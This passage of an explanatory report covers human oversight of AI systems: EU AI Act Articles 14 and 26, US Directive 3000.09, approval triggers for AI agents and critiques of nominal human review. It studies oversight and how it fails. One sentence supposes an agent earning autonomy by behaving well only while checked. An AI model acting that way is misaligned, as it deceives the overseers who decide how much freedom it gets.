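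| Approval of a plan | Slow at the start, faster once work begins | Low, or new in ways the plan allows for | Most steps reversible, with separate approval for the rest |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Slow enough for a person to notice and react | Moderate, if the person can follow the work | Mistakes must be easy to stop or undo |
| Remote advice on request | Any speed at which the system can wait safely | Occasional surprises that affect one machine at a time | The system must not commit itself before the answer arrives |
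| Prepared plays | Fast | Low, because people must have foreseen the situation | Reversible, or irreversible within limits set in advance |
| Independent judgments | Slow | High | Most useful before an irreversible decision |
| Automated reviewer | Fast, with many actions | Low, with clear boundaries | Mostly reversible, with a ban or human approval for the rest |

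## What do laws and official guidance require?

A law or official policy may require a person in a particular role when people and AI share work. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. A US military directive requires weapon designs to allow for human judgment. For AI agents, an international group of experts recommends that people make the decisions at the riskiest points and that agents that have proved reliable need fewer approvals.

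### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule on human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

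- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Meeting the last requirement takes more than an off switch. Switching off the pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure would stop the software but could kill the patient. A safer design might hold the last approved dose and call a nurse.

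Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, 4% will get past both. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

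Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The same software may therefore need closer oversight in an emergency department than on a quiet ward. But Article 14 doesn't automatically expand the human role when a quiet ward becomes busy. People must be able to notice problems and step in.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk. (California's order against Waymo also responded to particular conditions, taking driverless cars off freeways but not city streets.) Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise their own staff. Neither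 article limits how many systems one person may oversee or sets a share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 was due to start applying on 2 August 2026 but, as of December 2026, isn't yet binding. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

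| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use by these dates | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems already on the market by these dates | Only after a significant change in design |

A provider that has sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model. For example, a company could launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and sell it for years without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Developers update AI systems often, so the exemption may not last long in practice.

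Aviation and factory machinery will have their own rules. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including human oversight. This leaves room for differences between sectors, which seems sensible because some systems, such as automatic ground-collision avoidance, have to act before a pilot can respond. For machinery, the Commission must write rules that reflect the same requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

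### Human judgment over the use of force

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme.

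Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), weapon designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a vendor's summary, notes that it doesn't explicitly ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

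The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation, and "the use of force" covers more than the choice of a single target. For example, a commander can decide whether to switch on a ship's missile defences, for how long, and against what kinds of target. If 20 missiles then arrived within a minute, an operator who had to approve each response would have three seconds per missile. The directive allows the commander's earlier decision to count as human judgment.

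Much of the required judgment therefore comes before any fighting. The directive requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, as well as established training and tactics. Senior officials must also review some weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them.

If a weapon can't keep within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. This rule helps only if the system detects that it has reached a limit. It wouldn't help if the software mistook a bus inside the permitted area for a military truck.

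Directive 3000.09 may have changed since 2023. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to a blog post by the company Tech Jacks Solutions, his memorandum reportedly called for an update to the directive by about 3 September. The post also refers to a confirmed update, but it is unclear whether that was this update or an earlier one.

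People also disagree about what the policy should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the department's definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover planning software like the tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments, even though a plan made with them could determine whom a weapon hits.

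A Senate defence bill would partly fill this gap. It would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve, and it hadn't reached the Senate floor when the article was published.

### Letting AI agents earn autonomy

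The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a report on research priorities and has no legal force. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, the last of which is human oversight.

Since nobody can approve every action an AI agent takes in a long task, official guidance recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use AI to help with checking. The organisation that deploys the agent chooses the combination.

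Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that lists four triggers for human approval. The examples here are for an online shop's agent.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| High-stakes decision | Signing a large contract with a supplier |
| Irreversible action | Deleting customer records for good |
| Outlier behaviour | Issuing a hundred times the usual number of refunds |
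| Boundary set by the user | Writing to a journalist, if the owner requires approval for this |

Outlier behaviour is the most useful trigger for human review when conditions are changing, because it can apply even when each action is within the rules. For example, it could catch a pricing error that made ten thousand customers eligible for a refund on the same morning.

Products can also combine several kinds of oversight. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites for people, asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. It required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks.

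Bengio and colleagues want developers to use performance data to decide when to relax an agent's approval requirements, instead of fixing its level of autonomy in advance. Developers need more data when a mistake could do more harm. About 300 checked actions without a serious error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors is below 1%, but showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A developer might therefore soon let an agent restart crashed programs without approval, but the agent might never do enough database deletions for the developer to stop approving those.

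An agent's good record is evidence only about similar conditions, so an agent that has earned autonomy should still have less freedom in unfamiliar ones, as Zhu and Cai's rule requires. An agent could also earn autonomy by behaving well only while people were checking it. The companion report doesn't address agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that governance hasn't kept up with how developers grant and adjust autonomy.

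### When the required person can't do the job

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. The promise of a human check can then make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system.

Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism, that rules for AI agents list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. For example, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a radiologist can know about the bias and still accept the software's wrong answer. The low rate at which people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's study suggests that this weakness is serious, at least for long series of routine approvals.

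Some mistakes are almost impossible for even a careful reader to spot in the output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication became public only after a university researcher alerted the media. A reviewer would have had to look up the judgment to catch it, so a rule requiring human review of a document achieves little unless reviewers have the time and sources to check it.

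Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead. This would be slower than naming an overseer, but it would expose an unworkable arrangement before it did harm.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding human oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. For example, a recruitment system would still be high-risk even if a manager approved every rejection.

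### Who takes the blame

A required overseer may also take the blame for a failure they couldn't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The nurse who has eight seconds per approval and can't see the sensor trace could end up in this position. If a loose sensor leads to a fatal dose, the hospital's records will show that the nurse approved it, but may not show that the nurse had no real chance of noticing the fault.

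The AI Act gives the nurse some protection because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The hospital would be in breach if it gave its overseers too little training or support. But the nurse's employer or professional regulator could still blame the nurse under other rules. The US directive puts more responsibility on individuals. According to the Department of Defense, the directive requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

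### Accountability and the right to appeal

One defence of required oversight is that it does more than catch errors. If a named person is responsible for a decision, people harmed by it know whom to question, and that person has a reason to insist on better tools or more time.

However, an organisation can be accountable without a person approving each decision. Li and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after their trip, although the airline didn't allow claims after travel. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the passenger didn't need to find an employee who had approved the answer. Holding the company that chose the system responsible also reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

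The case for human involvement is stronger when people appeal a decision. Under the AI Act, deployers of AI systems that help make decisions about people in listed sensitive areas will have to tell those people that AI is being used. Bengio and colleagues note that the Act also gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of certain decisions that affect them. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions and have a person review them.

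Appeals can make errors easier to find. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications, 50 of them wrongly. If a clerk reviewed every refusal, one case in 20 would be a mistake. If 100 applicants appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused, three appeals in 10 are justified. The clerk then has more reason to look closely, and applicants can supply evidence that the software lacked, such as a recent payslip. But the other 20 wrongly refused applicants don't appeal, so the bank still has to check some refusals at random.

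An appeal also comes after the decision, which is too late for a missile strike or a fatal dose. Someone has to be responsible for such actions before they happen. Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act. Approval from someone without these does little to protect other people.
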